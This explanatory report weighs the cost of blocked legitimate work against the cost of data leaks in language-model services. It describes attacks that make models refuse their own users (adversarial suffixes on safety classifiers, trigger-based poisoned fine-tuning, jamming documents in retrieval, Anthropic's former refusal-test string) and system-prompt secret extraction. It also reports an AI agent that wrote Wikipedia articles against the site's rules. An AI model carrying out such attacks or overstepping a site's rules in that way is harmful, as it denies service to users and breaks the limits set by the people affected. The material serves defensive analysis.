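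An operator can make refusals less informative by having the model refuse every question of a given kind, whatever the true answer. The support desk would then refuse to discuss fraud investigations even with a customer who has proved her identity and wants to know why her own account is frozen. Protecting confidentiality this way reduces availability somewhat, unless the software checks her identity before the model gets involved.

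### Blocked users and unapproved tools

A refusal may also cause a leak outside the system that refused. For example, the approved model might refuse to process a customer's email because it mentions hacking. With the customer waiting, the support clerk might paste the email and the account record into a personal chatbot account and get a good answer. The operator's log would show one blocked request and no disclosure, although the customer's record would now be with a company that has no agreement to protect it. People often call this use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI".

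Security researchers worried about this kind of behaviour long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed "psychological acceptability" among its design principles, meaning that an interface should be easy enough to use that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly" (quoted in *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*). Adams and Sasse's *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) argued that staff often behave insecurely because of how their organisation implements security and how little they know about it. Requiring stronger passwords, for instance, can make them so hard to remember that people write them down.

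In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the benefits and burdens to the employees themselves. People tolerate a certain amount of trouble before compliance falls, so the researchers advise organisations to use this limited goodwill where it matters most. A later interview study of 126 employees, *Comply or die is dead*, likewise reports that people broke policies when security seemed to conflict with getting their work done. On this view, every false refusal uses up some of the clerk's patience and may leave little for the warning not to paste records elsewhere.

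The interviews are good evidence about motives because people described why they had broken rules, but they do not measure how many leaks resulted, and they predate language models. Accounts from 2026 provide more direct evidence. Hugging Face clearly changed models because guardrails had blocked its investigation, but it moved to a model on its own machines, which kept its credentials in-house. Security specialists told InternetUA that restrictions push people towards other models, but this was an opinion, and they gave no comparison to support it. None of this establishes that refusals lead employees to leak data.

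A survey might find that people who meet more refusals also use more unapproved tools, but this wouldn't show that refusals are the cause, since technical staff might do more of both for unrelated reasons. To test whether refusals lead people to use these tools, a company could tighten or loosen a filter for some randomly chosen teams before the others, then compare how much data each team sent to outside AI services.

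If clerks pasted even 1% of the support desk's 999 wrongly blocked emails into outside tools, about ten customers' messages a day would leave the company. The filter stops 95 attacks a day, but some of those would have failed anyway, so the net number of leaks it prevents could be considerably smaller than 95.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

All the leaks inside the system start with a model that has the secret in its context, the text it can draw on when it writes. An operator can often keep the secret out of the context. To tell a customer when her card will arrive, the model needs the delivery date but not her loan history, so the software can fetch only the date. If the reply must include her address, the model can write a placeholder, and ordinary code can fill in the address after checking who she is. The customer then gets her answer, and the model has no need to refuse.

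Lee and Lee tested a control of this kind, a program between the database and the model that removes protected fields before the model receives the document. They ran the nine set-ups with and without it, on both legitimate and adversarial tasks.

| Measure | Instructions in the prompt only | Program removes the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed | 219 of 220 | 219 of 220 |
| Leaks in legitimate tasks | 5 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
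| Leaks in adversarial tasks | 56 of 219 | 0 of 219 |

One small open-weight model produced 47 of the 56 adversarial leaks, so the improvement would be smaller for most operators. But even the models that never leaked had received the protected names in every task, and an operator relying on instructions alone would have had to trust them not to reveal those names each time.

The control did not reduce the number of completed tasks because the legitimate tasks did not need the hidden names. But a clerk tracing a misdelivered card needs the address, and removing it would stop the work. The program also exposed the protected value in all seven cases that the researchers could score where the value was in free text, such as a remarks field. This is a serious limitation for a support desk, where much of the input is free text and a customer may paste her card number into a complaint.

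Checks outside the model can also slow a service down. In a separate test, Lee and Lee looked up an agent's permission before every action, which added about 20 milliseconds to each, or one second to a 50-step task. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed almost all of the delay. But when they withdrew the permission, the system approved 99 more actions over about five seconds.

Leaving a secret in the context and relying on refusals is particularly risky if an attacker can keep trying. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and told each model to refuse politely if anyone asked for it. A human-guided AI agent then tried to extract the code from 363 models and succeeded with 296. A model counted as a failure if it revealed the code once, even if it had refused many times before. This standard would be harsh for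 ordinary behaviour, but it is reasonable for a secret because an attacker needs to learn it only once. If a model refused 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of success.

The code was meaningless, so models might guard a recognisable credential more carefully. The study also doesn't show that the other 67 models are secure, because the researchers had not finished with 50 of them and discarded 17. Its advice to keep secrets out of system prompts and enforce critical rules with ordinary code is still sound, and following it barely reduces availability when the model never needed the secret.

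### When breakage and leakage move together

When an operator changes only how readily a control blocks or deletes, reducing leakage increases breakage, and vice versa. Goel and Gurevych tested a filter that edited each draft without knowing the task. Averaged over three models, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also deleted items the recipient needed.

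Refusals do stop some leaks. GPT-5.4 refused 49 of the 117 tasks and leaked in 22 of the 68 it attempted. If it would have leaked at the same rate in the tasks it refused, its refusals prevented about 16 leaks and left about three tasks unfinished for each leak prevented. It may have refused the riskier requests, in which case it prevented more.

A model can leak less and complete more tasks when it better understands who needs what information. Goel and Gurevych added an instruction to name the recipient, and what that recipient could appropriately see, before writing anything. GPT-5.4's completion rate rose from 44.4% to 83.8%, while its leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 37.9% to 11.2%. This instruction and two others improved both measures for every model they tested. They call the instructions strictly better than the filter, which overstates the result because the filter left slightly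 less leakage. But models completed more than three times as many tasks with the instructions as with the filter.

These results are compatible with the finding that stern secrecy warnings can backfire. Goel and Gurevych told the models how to choose what to include, whereas Fairoze and colleagues told them to protect one number. The scoring in *Capable but Careless* also counted only recognisable mentions, so it would have missed a secret that an attacker could infer from what the model avoided.

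Switching to a model that is worse at selecting information can increase both incomplete tasks and leaks. In the same 117 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 left 18.8% of tasks incomplete and leaked in 13.7%, while Kimi K2.6 left 56.4% incomplete and leaked in 62.4%. Tightening a filter that doesn't address the cause of a leak could have a similar effect. If the support desk discloses an address because its software fetched the wrong customer's record, a stricter filter for hacking terms will block more legitimate email and give the clerks more reason to paste records into their own chatbots, without preventing the next disclosure.

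## Attacks that make a system refuse its own users

If a bank locks an account after three wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock her out by typing three wrong passwords. She then can't pay her rent, although nobody has touched her money. The bank can shorten the lock or let her prove her identity another way, but as long as it blocks people on suspicion, anyone who can make her account look suspicious can still lock her out.

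Filters around language models block requests whose text looks suspicious. An outsider who gets such text into a user's harmless request can cause a false positive and deny the user an answer. Because this is deliberate, it fits NIST's attack-based definition of an availability breakdown, while accidental refusals do not.

### Who can cause a refusal

The attacker must be able to get text into the input of the model or its filter, or to influence the model's training. Several kinds of people can do one or the other.

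| Who | Where they act | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who writes to the support desk | The email | An automated check on their own message never finishes |
| Someone who writes reviews or web pages | Documents that the system looks up | The system stops answering an awkward question |
| Someone who can change a user's software | Saved text that the software adds to every request | That user loses the service |
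| A supplier of training data or of a modified model | The model itself | The model refuses a chosen topic or group of users |

Attacks that make a system refuse its own users do not have to exhaust its computing capacity, as denial-of-service attacks usually do. *From Shield to Target* (2026), by contrast, describes an attack of the usual kind on the guardrails of AI agents. Planted text makes the guardrail model reason at such length that it uses 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. In complete systems, delays grew by a factor of up to 148. Operators can detect such an attack from slower responses and higher bills, and they can cap the tokens a guardrail may use. However, a guardrail that fails open when it reaches the cap will let harmful text through.

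A false positive uses almost no capacity. The filter responds promptly and the servers stay idle, so limiting how many requests each person can send does little to prevent these attacks. One piece of text in the right place may be enough to make the system refuse its own users.

### Turning a safety filter against harmless requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies attacks that deny service to users by causing false positives, in which a safeguard blocks safe requests. The paper, first posted in 2024, appears to have introduced this idea. Most research on attacking safeguards has looked for false negatives, in which harmful requests get through.

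The researchers tried two routes. The first uses prompt templates, the saved text that many programs wrap around whatever the user types. An attacker might alter a template through a flaw in the program, or trick the user into installing a bad one, and every later request would then carry the attacker's text. To find text that worked, the researchers started with openly harmful sentences and had a program change and shorten them, keeping versions that still made the safeguard reject harmless questions. The results were often only 30 to 40 characters long and read like garbled English.

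The second route is poisoned fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, and in this attack some of those examples showed the model refusing harmless requests. In one version, the model learned to refuse only when a request contained a trigger, an ordinary-looking sentence that the attacker would also have to insert.

The table shows the share of harmless requests that each safeguard rejected. Llama Guard is a safety classifier from Meta that anyone can download, while the other three are chat models that refuse requests themselves. The first two columns are for text at the end of the request.

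| Safeguard | Inserted text, attacker can inspect the model | Inserted text, attacker can only send queries | Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | Not tested |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 52.7% | 77.8% |
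| GPT-4o | Not tested | 15.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers also tested the attack with a list of toxic words banned from the inserted text, which partly answers the objection that a filter is right to reject a question with part of a bomb-making request attached. Llama Guard 3 still rejected 97.6% of requests, though the rate for the original Llama Guard fell to 81.3%. Llama Guard 3, the newest version, was also the easiest to trigger when the text appeared at a random position, with a rate of 83.5% compared with 53.5% for the original. Meta's improvements had evidently not made the classifier harder to fool into rejecting safe requests.

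Text that the researchers had developed on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests, compared with 65.8% for Llama Guard 2. They suggest that GPT-4o was less affected because it is a reasoning model, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o does not work through a problem at length before it answers.

The template route also demands a lot of the attacker, who must be able to rewrite files on a user's computer. Someone with that access could simply break the program, but a refusal conceals the attack because the user sees a message about policy and may blame the provider or her own wording.

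Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two existing defences, one of which makes random changes to the text before the filter reads it. The defences reduced the attack's success, at best to around 40%, but in ordinary use they left the filter catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of safe ones. At those rates, the support desk's filter would miss at least 70 of its 100 hostile emails a day and block about 10,000 legitimate ones.

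### Later attacks on models

Later studies have mostly extended the idea to other targets and kinds of failure, so they don't show how well the original attack would work on the classifiers that providers now run. An attacker may not need such an elaborate method to trigger those classifiers, since at Hugging Face the intruder's commands blocked the investigation just by being in the log.

Wu and colleagues searched for short texts that would make a model less useful in general, without specifying how it should fail. They chose one text for each of four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and added it unchanged to questions from nine benchmarks. Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and they fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Instructions the researchers wrote by hand, such as those urging caution or verbosity, lowered scores by only 12.1 points.

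The models failed in different ways. In a review of 250 damaged answers from each model, 88% of Qwen's had collapsed into very short output, and 96.8% of Mistral's rambled off task. Most of Gemma's had formatting faults. Of Llama's, 61.2% were well-formed but wrong, which is a loss of integrity. A monitor that counted refusals would have missed most of this damage. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, so for now it applies mainly to models an attacker can download.

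Attacks that poison training data have also become more selective. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attacker who wants a model to refuse harmless questions about one topic, or from one group such as lawyers, and otherwise behave normally. This attacker can mix about 1,500 poisoned examples with some 8,500 ordinary ones. An operator who tested such a model only on general questions could easily approve it.

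However, planted refusals may not survive further training. *Watch your steps* (2025) tried to hide a general tendency to refuse that would appear only after a user fine-tuned the model. When the user's data was Alpaca, a common dataset of instructions with helpful answers, the tendency never appeared. This is unsurprising, since the data taught the model to comply.

### Documents that stop a system from answering

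Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, an attacker can add one that makes the model refuse to answer. This requires much less access than changing the service's software or training data.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses the term "jamming" for attacks that make a system refuse its own users. For instance, a restaurant owner who can't delete bad reviews could try to stop a system from summarising them by posting a review of his own. In the paper's experiments, the attacker could add only one document per question and the system retrieved five, so the model normally still had four genuine ones.

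The experiments used 100 questions from each of two collections and counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the planted document was added but not afterwards. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model and the set-up. The system retrieved the planted document more than 97% of the time for its target question and never for any other, so the damage was narrow and would be hard to notice.

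A cruder document, which told the model to ignore everything else and decline, stopped it from answering up to 90% of questions. This attack depends on the model obeying instructions it finds in documents, a weakness developers have been trying to fix.

The planted documents rarely worked on models other than the one they were built for. They blocked at most 19% of questions on another small model, and at most 13% on eight larger or commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers built documents against three commercial models directly, they jammed three of ten questions on two of them and one of ten on GPT-4o. The models are from 2024, the samples are tiny, and the researchers reach no firm conclusion about whether larger models are harder or easier to jam. The attack is also easy to notice while it is under way, because each document took about 160 rounds of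 trial and error with some 32 variants per round, or roughly 5,000 near-identical questions.

Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Llama-2-7B, which ranked on one benchmark as the most trustworthy of the three models compared, was the most vulnerable. With so few models, this is suggestive at best. Documents designed to make a model say it lacked information worked about as well as those designed to make it call the question unsafe, so caution about harm was not the only weakness.

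Several defences helped. The planted documents were mostly gibberish, and a standard measure of how unnatural a text is averaged 291 for them and 16 for genuine documents, so a filter could separate the two quite reliably. Rewording each question before looking anything up cut jamming to between 2% and 16%. Depending on the model, rewording also made the system fail on 5% to 14% of questions that it could otherwise answer. In one case, the rewording program turned a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model explained Passover instead. However, rewording also let the system answer a similar number of questions that it otherwise couldn't.

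Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found a way around the first two defences in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. They used a language model to write planted documents that read naturally. The documents claim that sources conflict or that the matter is disputed, which leads the model to give a fluent but noncommittal answer instead of a refusal. For example, a system under this attack that was asked where the song "Hotel California" came from would discuss the song at some length without answering the question.

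In the main tests, between 80% and 98% of answers became empty in this way, and at most 14.5% became outright refusals. The filter for unnatural text did little better than chance on one set of questions, and on financial questions it rated the planted documents as more natural than the real ones. Rewording the questions lowered the success rate by only a few points.

The high figures should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. The researchers used the same automatic score to improve the documents and to measure the damage, which favours the attack, although they also checked the score against human ratings and other automatic judges. The main tests also used Llama-2 and Mistral models that were already old. Still, an operator would find these failures harder to diagnose than refusals, because a vague answer looks just like one caused by a gap in the documents.

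### Anthropic's refusal-test string

Until 2026, anyone could stop a Claude model without any search or optimisation, because Anthropic had published a fixed string of characters that always caused a refusal. The string let developers check that their programs could cope when a classifier cut off a response, without having to write something harmful.

The string also worked when an outsider supplied it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an outsider could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages and the logs that a program passes to the model. One copy could block a whole conversation, because the program resent it with every later message until someone removed it. Frichette classes this as a risk in how developers combine untrusted text with their prompts, not as a flaw in Claude. That seems a little generous to Anthropic, which chose to make the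 test work anywhere in the prompt.

People could also use the string to avoid scrutiny. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes an automated audit of a company's design document. If the document contains the string, perhaps in a footer, the model stops before checking anything, and the record of the run may look like a normal completion. He advises operators to record such an audit as incomplete.

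Putting several users' messages in one request makes the damage worse. Suppose the support desk saved money by sending its emails to the model in batches of 50. If 100 hostile senders each sent one email containing a trigger, and each email landed in a different batch, the desk would lose 5,000 emails, 4,900 of them legitimate. With one email per request, it would lose only the 100 hostile emails.

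The best-documented use of the string was against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that ran on Claude and had been writing Wikipedia articles in violation of the site's rules. Volunteers flagged its work in March 2026, and an editor then used the string as a countermeasure, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. According to the agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), someone had put the string on its talk page, where editors leave public messages, and the session ended each time its scheduled program fetched the page.

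Finding the cause took twelve hours. The program left no error message, and the logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing. The string was still in the saved context from earlier runs, which is probably why.

Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work. Both accounts may be partly right, since the scheduled program could have failed while the agent kept running elsewhere and complaining about it. The agent's account is more specific, but it may be unreliable because it comes from a language model that is also an interested party.

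Anthropic had changed the behaviour by May 2026, when Frichette marked the technique as obsolete. Anthropic's guide to refusals no longer mentions a test string. The change blocked the easiest attack of this kind, but it did not address text that triggers a classifier because of its content.

It also took a tool away from people who had used the string to protect themselves. The blogger behind Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, had added the string to every page of his site. When he asked Claude about one of them, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. He was entitled to decide what appeared on his own site, just as Wikipedia's editors were entitled to keep out an agent that broke their rules. But the string stopped Claude for readers who wanted a summary as well as for spammers, and it had no effect on spammers who used other companies' models.

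### The dilemma for defenders

Malware authors have tried something similar without a special string. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that at least one spyware developer puts text about nuclear and biological weapons at the top of the program. The text is in a comment, which the computer skips, so the spyware runs as usual. But a security tool that gives the start of the file to a language model may get a refusal instead of a verdict.

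The security team then has to decide what to do with files that the model refused to read. If it lets them through, the spyware gets in, but if it quarantines them, anyone who can add a comment to a shared piece of software can have that software quarantined. A filter that ignored text that looks hostile would avoid both problems, but it would miss the text that really is hostile. The defences that Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested came close to doing this, and the filter then missed most unsafe requests.

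The choice is hardest when the filter receives everything as one block of text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. A request to check a file for malware is harmless whatever the file contains, so a filter that could separate the request from the file could let the analysis go ahead. Some methods train models to make a related distinction, between instructions and the data they apply to. Shafran and colleagues' optimised documents jammed 5% to 20% of questions on models trained with one such method, SecAlign, compared with 25% to 60% on the same models without it. The test used only 20 questions, and the researchers warn that a model trained this way may also ignore some legitimate instructions.

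Even if a system could perfectly separate a user's request from the material that comes with it, a filter that judged only the request would miss dangerous material. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could put the details in an attached file and ask the model only to correct the mistakes in the file, and the filter would approve the request.

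## Weighing the cost of blocked work against the cost of a leak

Every filter makes some mistakes, so an operator has to decide how likely a leak must be before the filter blocks a response. The right threshold depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with a blocked request. If a leak would do much more harm, it can be sensible to block a response that is probably safe.

### The threshold rule

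Suppose the support desk has a draft reply and must either release it or block it. Let p be the probability that releasing it would cause a leak, L the loss from a leak, and B the loss from blocking legitimate work. If the desk releases the reply, its expected loss is pL. If it blocks the reply, it loses B only when the reply was legitimate, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

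pL > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L).

If L is $500 and B is $20, the threshold is 20/520, or about 3.8%. The desk should then block a reply that has a 5% chance of causing a leak, even though 95% of such replies are harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. In its example, a bank rationally declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to security alerts. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

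The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and ordinary emails gives one email a score of 90%. That score may be accurate for the training mixture, but at the support desk only one email in a thousand is hostile. Elkan's formula for adjusting to a new base rate (here, the share of emails that are hostile) turns the 90% into about 0.9%. That is below the 3.8% threshold, so the desk should release the reply, whereas an operator using the raw score would block it.

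The operator also has to know both the cost of a leak and the cost of a blocked email. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that give only one of the two costs, and the correct response is to give a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. An operator that has estimated the cost of a leak but not the cost of a blocked email is in the same position.

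Both costs must also use the same baseline. The simple formula assumes that releasing a legitimate reply and blocking a leak each cost nothing. Elkan shows that baselines are easy to get wrong, using a published cost table for bank loans that charged the bank 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash is the same after either rejection, so the two entries should have been equal. The support desk would make a similar mistake if it counted the goodwill from an answered email as a gain and also counted the lack of it from a blocked email as a loss.

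The harm from a leak or from blocked work can differ from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 payment when the chance is above about 4%. By the same logic, a support desk should need less evidence of a leak to block a reply containing someone's full account history than to block one containing a delivery date.

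### The support desk's filter in money

Each day, the support desk's filter stops 95 of 100 hostile emails and wrongly blocks 999 legitimate ones, or 1% of all legitimate emails. We assume that each hostile email that gets through causes a leak.

The filter saves money if 95L is greater than 999B, so a leak must cost more than about 10.5 times as much as a blocked request. If L is $500, the filter prevents $47,500 of losses a day and breaks even when B is about $47.50. If B is $20, the blocked work costs $19,980 a day and the desk still saves $27,520. If B is $100, the desk would do better without the filter.

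A filter can save money overall and still block too much, which an operator would miss by comparing it only with having no filter. Suppose that 200 of the 1,094 blocked emails had high scores and included 85 of the leaks, while the other 894 had lower scores and included 10. When B is $20, blocking the lower-scoring group costs $17,680 and prevents only $5,000 of losses. If the operator raised the threshold so that the filter blocked only the 200, its net saving would rise from $27,520 to $40,200 a day.

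At these prices, halving the false-positive rate would save about $10,000 a day, while catching the remaining five leaks would save only $2,500. The assumed false-positive rate of 1% therefore matters a great deal, and measured rates of false refusal vary widely between models and subjects.

To weigh blocked work against leaks, an operator needs a filter's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate material it blocks, but publications about filters often omit it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against planted documents. Twelve included no false-positive rate for the threshold the defence used.

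### Rarer leaks and costlier blocks

The same filter is much harder to justify when leaks are rarer, because it still blocks about 1,000 legitimate emails a day but stops fewer leaks.

| Attempted leaks a day | Leaks stopped, on average | Share of blocks that are right | How many times B a leak must cost | Break-even B if L is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 8.7% | 10.5 | $47.50 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 105 | $4.75 |
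| 1 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 1,053 | $0.48 |

If a clerk paid $30 an hour spends five minutes on each blocked email, each one costs $2.50 in the clerk's time alone. At that cost, the filter would lose money if there were one attempted leak a day. But rare leaks may also be large. If the one daily attempt would expose the whole customer database at a cost of $1 million, the filter would be worthwhile as long as each blocked email cost less than about $950.

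Suppose an emergency service with the same volume of messages uses the support desk's filter. For one blocked request in 100, the delay causes $200,000 of harm, and for the other 99 it causes none, so B averages $2,000. If a leak still costs $500, the threshold is 2,000/2,500, and the service should release any reply that is less than 80% likely to cause a leak. The filter would cause about $2 million of harm a day while preventing $47,500 of losses. A leak would have to cost more than about $21,000 to justify using it.

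The operator needs a common scale for the two harms, but it doesn't have to be in dollars, which some people will object to assigning to an injury. Elkan notes that costs don't have to be money, and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. An operator that refuses to choose a scale still sets a threshold, which implies a ratio between the two harms that nobody has examined.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

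The operator can also pay someone to review doubtful cases, an option Kumar and Sahaym include in their version of the rule. Let A be the price of a review, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. A review is cheaper than releasing the reply when pL is greater than A, and cheaper than blocking it when (1 − p)B is greater than A. If A is $2.50, L is $500 and B is $20, the desk should release replies with p below 0.5%, block those with p above 87.5%, and send the rest to a clerk.

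Reviewing all 1,094 emails that the filter flags would take about 91 hours of clerks' time a day and cost $2,735, far less than the $19,980 the desk loses by blocking the legitimate ones. But this assumes that clerks review every email carefully. When 91% of the flagged emails are harmless, a busy clerk may start approving them without reading them properly. A review also takes time that someone in an emergency may not have.

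In some services, a warning can replace blocking and disrupt users less. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which questions to a clinical system will end in a rejected answer. For a system that would withhold the answer, the researchers set the threshold so that the model raised only three false alarms in the whole test set. For a system that would only show a flag, they allowed many more false alarms in order to find 94% to 99% of the bad cases, because an unnecessary flag harms the user much less than a missing answer. Flags suit answers that may be wrong, but they don't protect a secret from the person reading the answer, who sees it along with the flag.

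### Costs that an average hides

A customer can usually retry a blocked request or phone the desk, but nobody can undo the leak of her address to a stranger. The formula can account for this difference if the operator calculates B as the average loss across all blocked customers. If, for example, 90% of them get their answer another way after a delay worth $5, and the other 10% give up at a loss of $200 each, B is $24.50, not $200. Fallback routes lower B by raising the share of customers who get an answer.

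Another reason to hold a reply when in doubt is that a desk can release it later but cannot take back a reply it has sent. If better information is coming, such as the result of an identity check, waiting has a value that the formula omits.

Some leaks can be partly reversed, while some delays do permanent harm. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but if a thief empties a customer's account while her email sits in a blocked queue, she may never recover the money. For each kind of request, an operator should therefore check whether it could undo a leak or a delay.

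Rare, enormous losses cause a different problem, because an operator may never have seen one. Suppose that 999 leaks in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $400,000. The average is about $500. If the desk suffers one leak a day, the expensive kind happens about once in three years. A full year of records has a 69% chance of containing only $100 leaks, in which case the desk would set L at a fifth of its true value. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* describes cyber harm as highly skewed in this way, with a small fraction of attacks doing a disproportionate share of the damage. Even a correct average can mislead a small firm, because it might survive a thousand $400 losses but not one $400,000 loss.

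The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose that 2,000 of the desk's daily emails are about stolen accounts, and that 600 of the 999 wrongly blocked emails come from that group. The desk would report blocking 1% of legitimate mail while blocking at least 30% of people with stolen accounts and about 0.4% of everyone else. B is probably higher for the victims because they are losing money while they wait. An operator can calculate B separately for each topic and limit the share of any one group's mail that the filter may block.

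Attackers make p unstable because they can rewrite a message until it passes, so a probability estimated from last month's attacks may be too low for this month's. Kumar and Sahaym demonstrated this with filters that screen documents before a model reads them. After they changed the form of the planted documents, one filter still ranked most of them as more suspicious than ordinary ones, but it missed nearly all of them at its existing threshold. Elkan's adjustment for a new base rate doesn't fix this, because it assumes that only the frequency of attacks has changed, not what they look like. The operator has to re-estimate the probabilities on recent traffic and should expect the estimates to be least accurate just after attackers find a new method.

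An attacker who keeps trying will probably get through eventually, so the loss that matters is from the whole campaign. An operator may therefore do better to limit repeated attempts than to lower the threshold for everyone.

Finally, the operator doesn't bear all the losses. If the desk reveals a customer's details, the operator might pay $500 in compensation and staff time while the customer loses $3,000 to fraud. If the operator counted only its own loss, it would break even at $47.50 per blocked email. If it also counted the customer's loss, L would be $3,500 and the break-even B about $333, which would justify a considerably stricter filter.

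A block can also harm outsiders, for example when a thief uses a stolen account to trick the victim's friends while the victim's email goes unanswered. NIST's guide to classifying government information defines risk to include effects on individuals, other organisations and the nation. A private operator has less incentive to count those effects unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes it pay for them.

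### Absolute limits

Some harms are so large that many people would rather forbid a request than calculate whether to allow it. If someone asks for help spreading a dangerous pathogen, L includes the deaths of people who never used the service, and nobody has good data on p. With B at $20 and L at $10 billion, the threshold is two in a billion. No classifier can estimate probabilities that finely, so the calculation would seem precise but give no real guidance.

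A fixed prohibition avoids the need to weigh blocked work against a possible leak. It also makes it harder for an attacker to get past a safeguard by inventing a large benefit, and it lets outsiders check whether the company has kept its word. In Anthropic's verification programme for security work, for example, no level of approval permits extortion or the mass destruction of data.

Treating every refusal the same way would make most services useless. If the support desk regarded any chance of a leak as unacceptable, it would have to block every reply drawn from a customer's record, because p is never zero. An ordinary leak does real harm, but the harm has a limit, so it is reasonable to weigh it against the needs of the customers a stricter filter would block.

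Even when developers define an absolute limit precisely, the classifier that enforces it will also block some harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, models refused a fifth of the attempts that involved ordinary human proteins. Calling a limit absolute doesn't excuse those errors. Absolute limits are therefore easiest to justify when there are few of them, each is defined by what the response would enable, and qualified people whose legitimate work falls close to the line have some way to get access.

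### Pricing three security controls

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) propose a method for estimating the financial cost of a leak. They built a question-answering service on a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and Social Security numbers to search. They then used Garak, an automated tool, to attack the service in five ways, including asking for personal data and hiding instructions in retrieved documents.

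To estimate each attack's chance of success, they used Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. This prevents a small test from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, all 50 attempts to extract personal data from the unprotected service succeeded, which gives 51/52, or about 98%. They then simulated each attack 10,000 times, drawing a random loss from a range based on published breach costs whenever the attack succeeded. For personal data, the range ran from $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 as the most likely value.

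They repeated the attacks with each of three controls and calculated the "return on control", the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's price, which they assumed was $30,000 for every control.

| Control | Successful personal-data attacks, of 50 | Successful prompt injections, of 500 | Expected loss, all five attacks | Return on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | $313,712 | – |
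| Access control | 0 | 0 | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Redaction of personal details | 0 | 500 | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails, checking the output | 50 | 500 | $312,256 | 0.05 |

The controls that kept personal data away from the model worked far better than the one that checked its output. This agrees with Lee and Lee's experiment, in which a program removed protected fields before the model could read them. The return of 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails is probably random variation in the simulation, because it didn't reduce the success rate of any of the five attacks. This result applies to the configuration tested, and a more careful one might do better. The unprotected model was also unusually weak, so an operator with a stronger model would gain less from any of the controls.

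The method's main weakness is that it leaves out B, the cost of blocked work. Moulton and colleagues assumed that controls can reduce failures "without compromising utility" and didn't test any of them on legitimate requests, so a control that blocked all work would look excellent in their figures. They simulated access control by making the personal records unavailable to every search, which would have blocked authorised clerks as well as attackers.

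Including the cost of blocked work could change the ranking. Access control's expected loss is about $115,000 lower than redaction's. If each blocked request costs $20, access control would lose that advantage if it blocked about 5,800 more legitimate requests than redaction. The support desk's filter blocks that many in six days. The $115,000 covers one attack of each kind, so an operator would also have to estimate how many attacks to expect over the period in which it counts blocked requests. It could then subtract the cost of blocked work from the reduction in expected loss and divide the result by the control's price.

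### Weighing attack against defence

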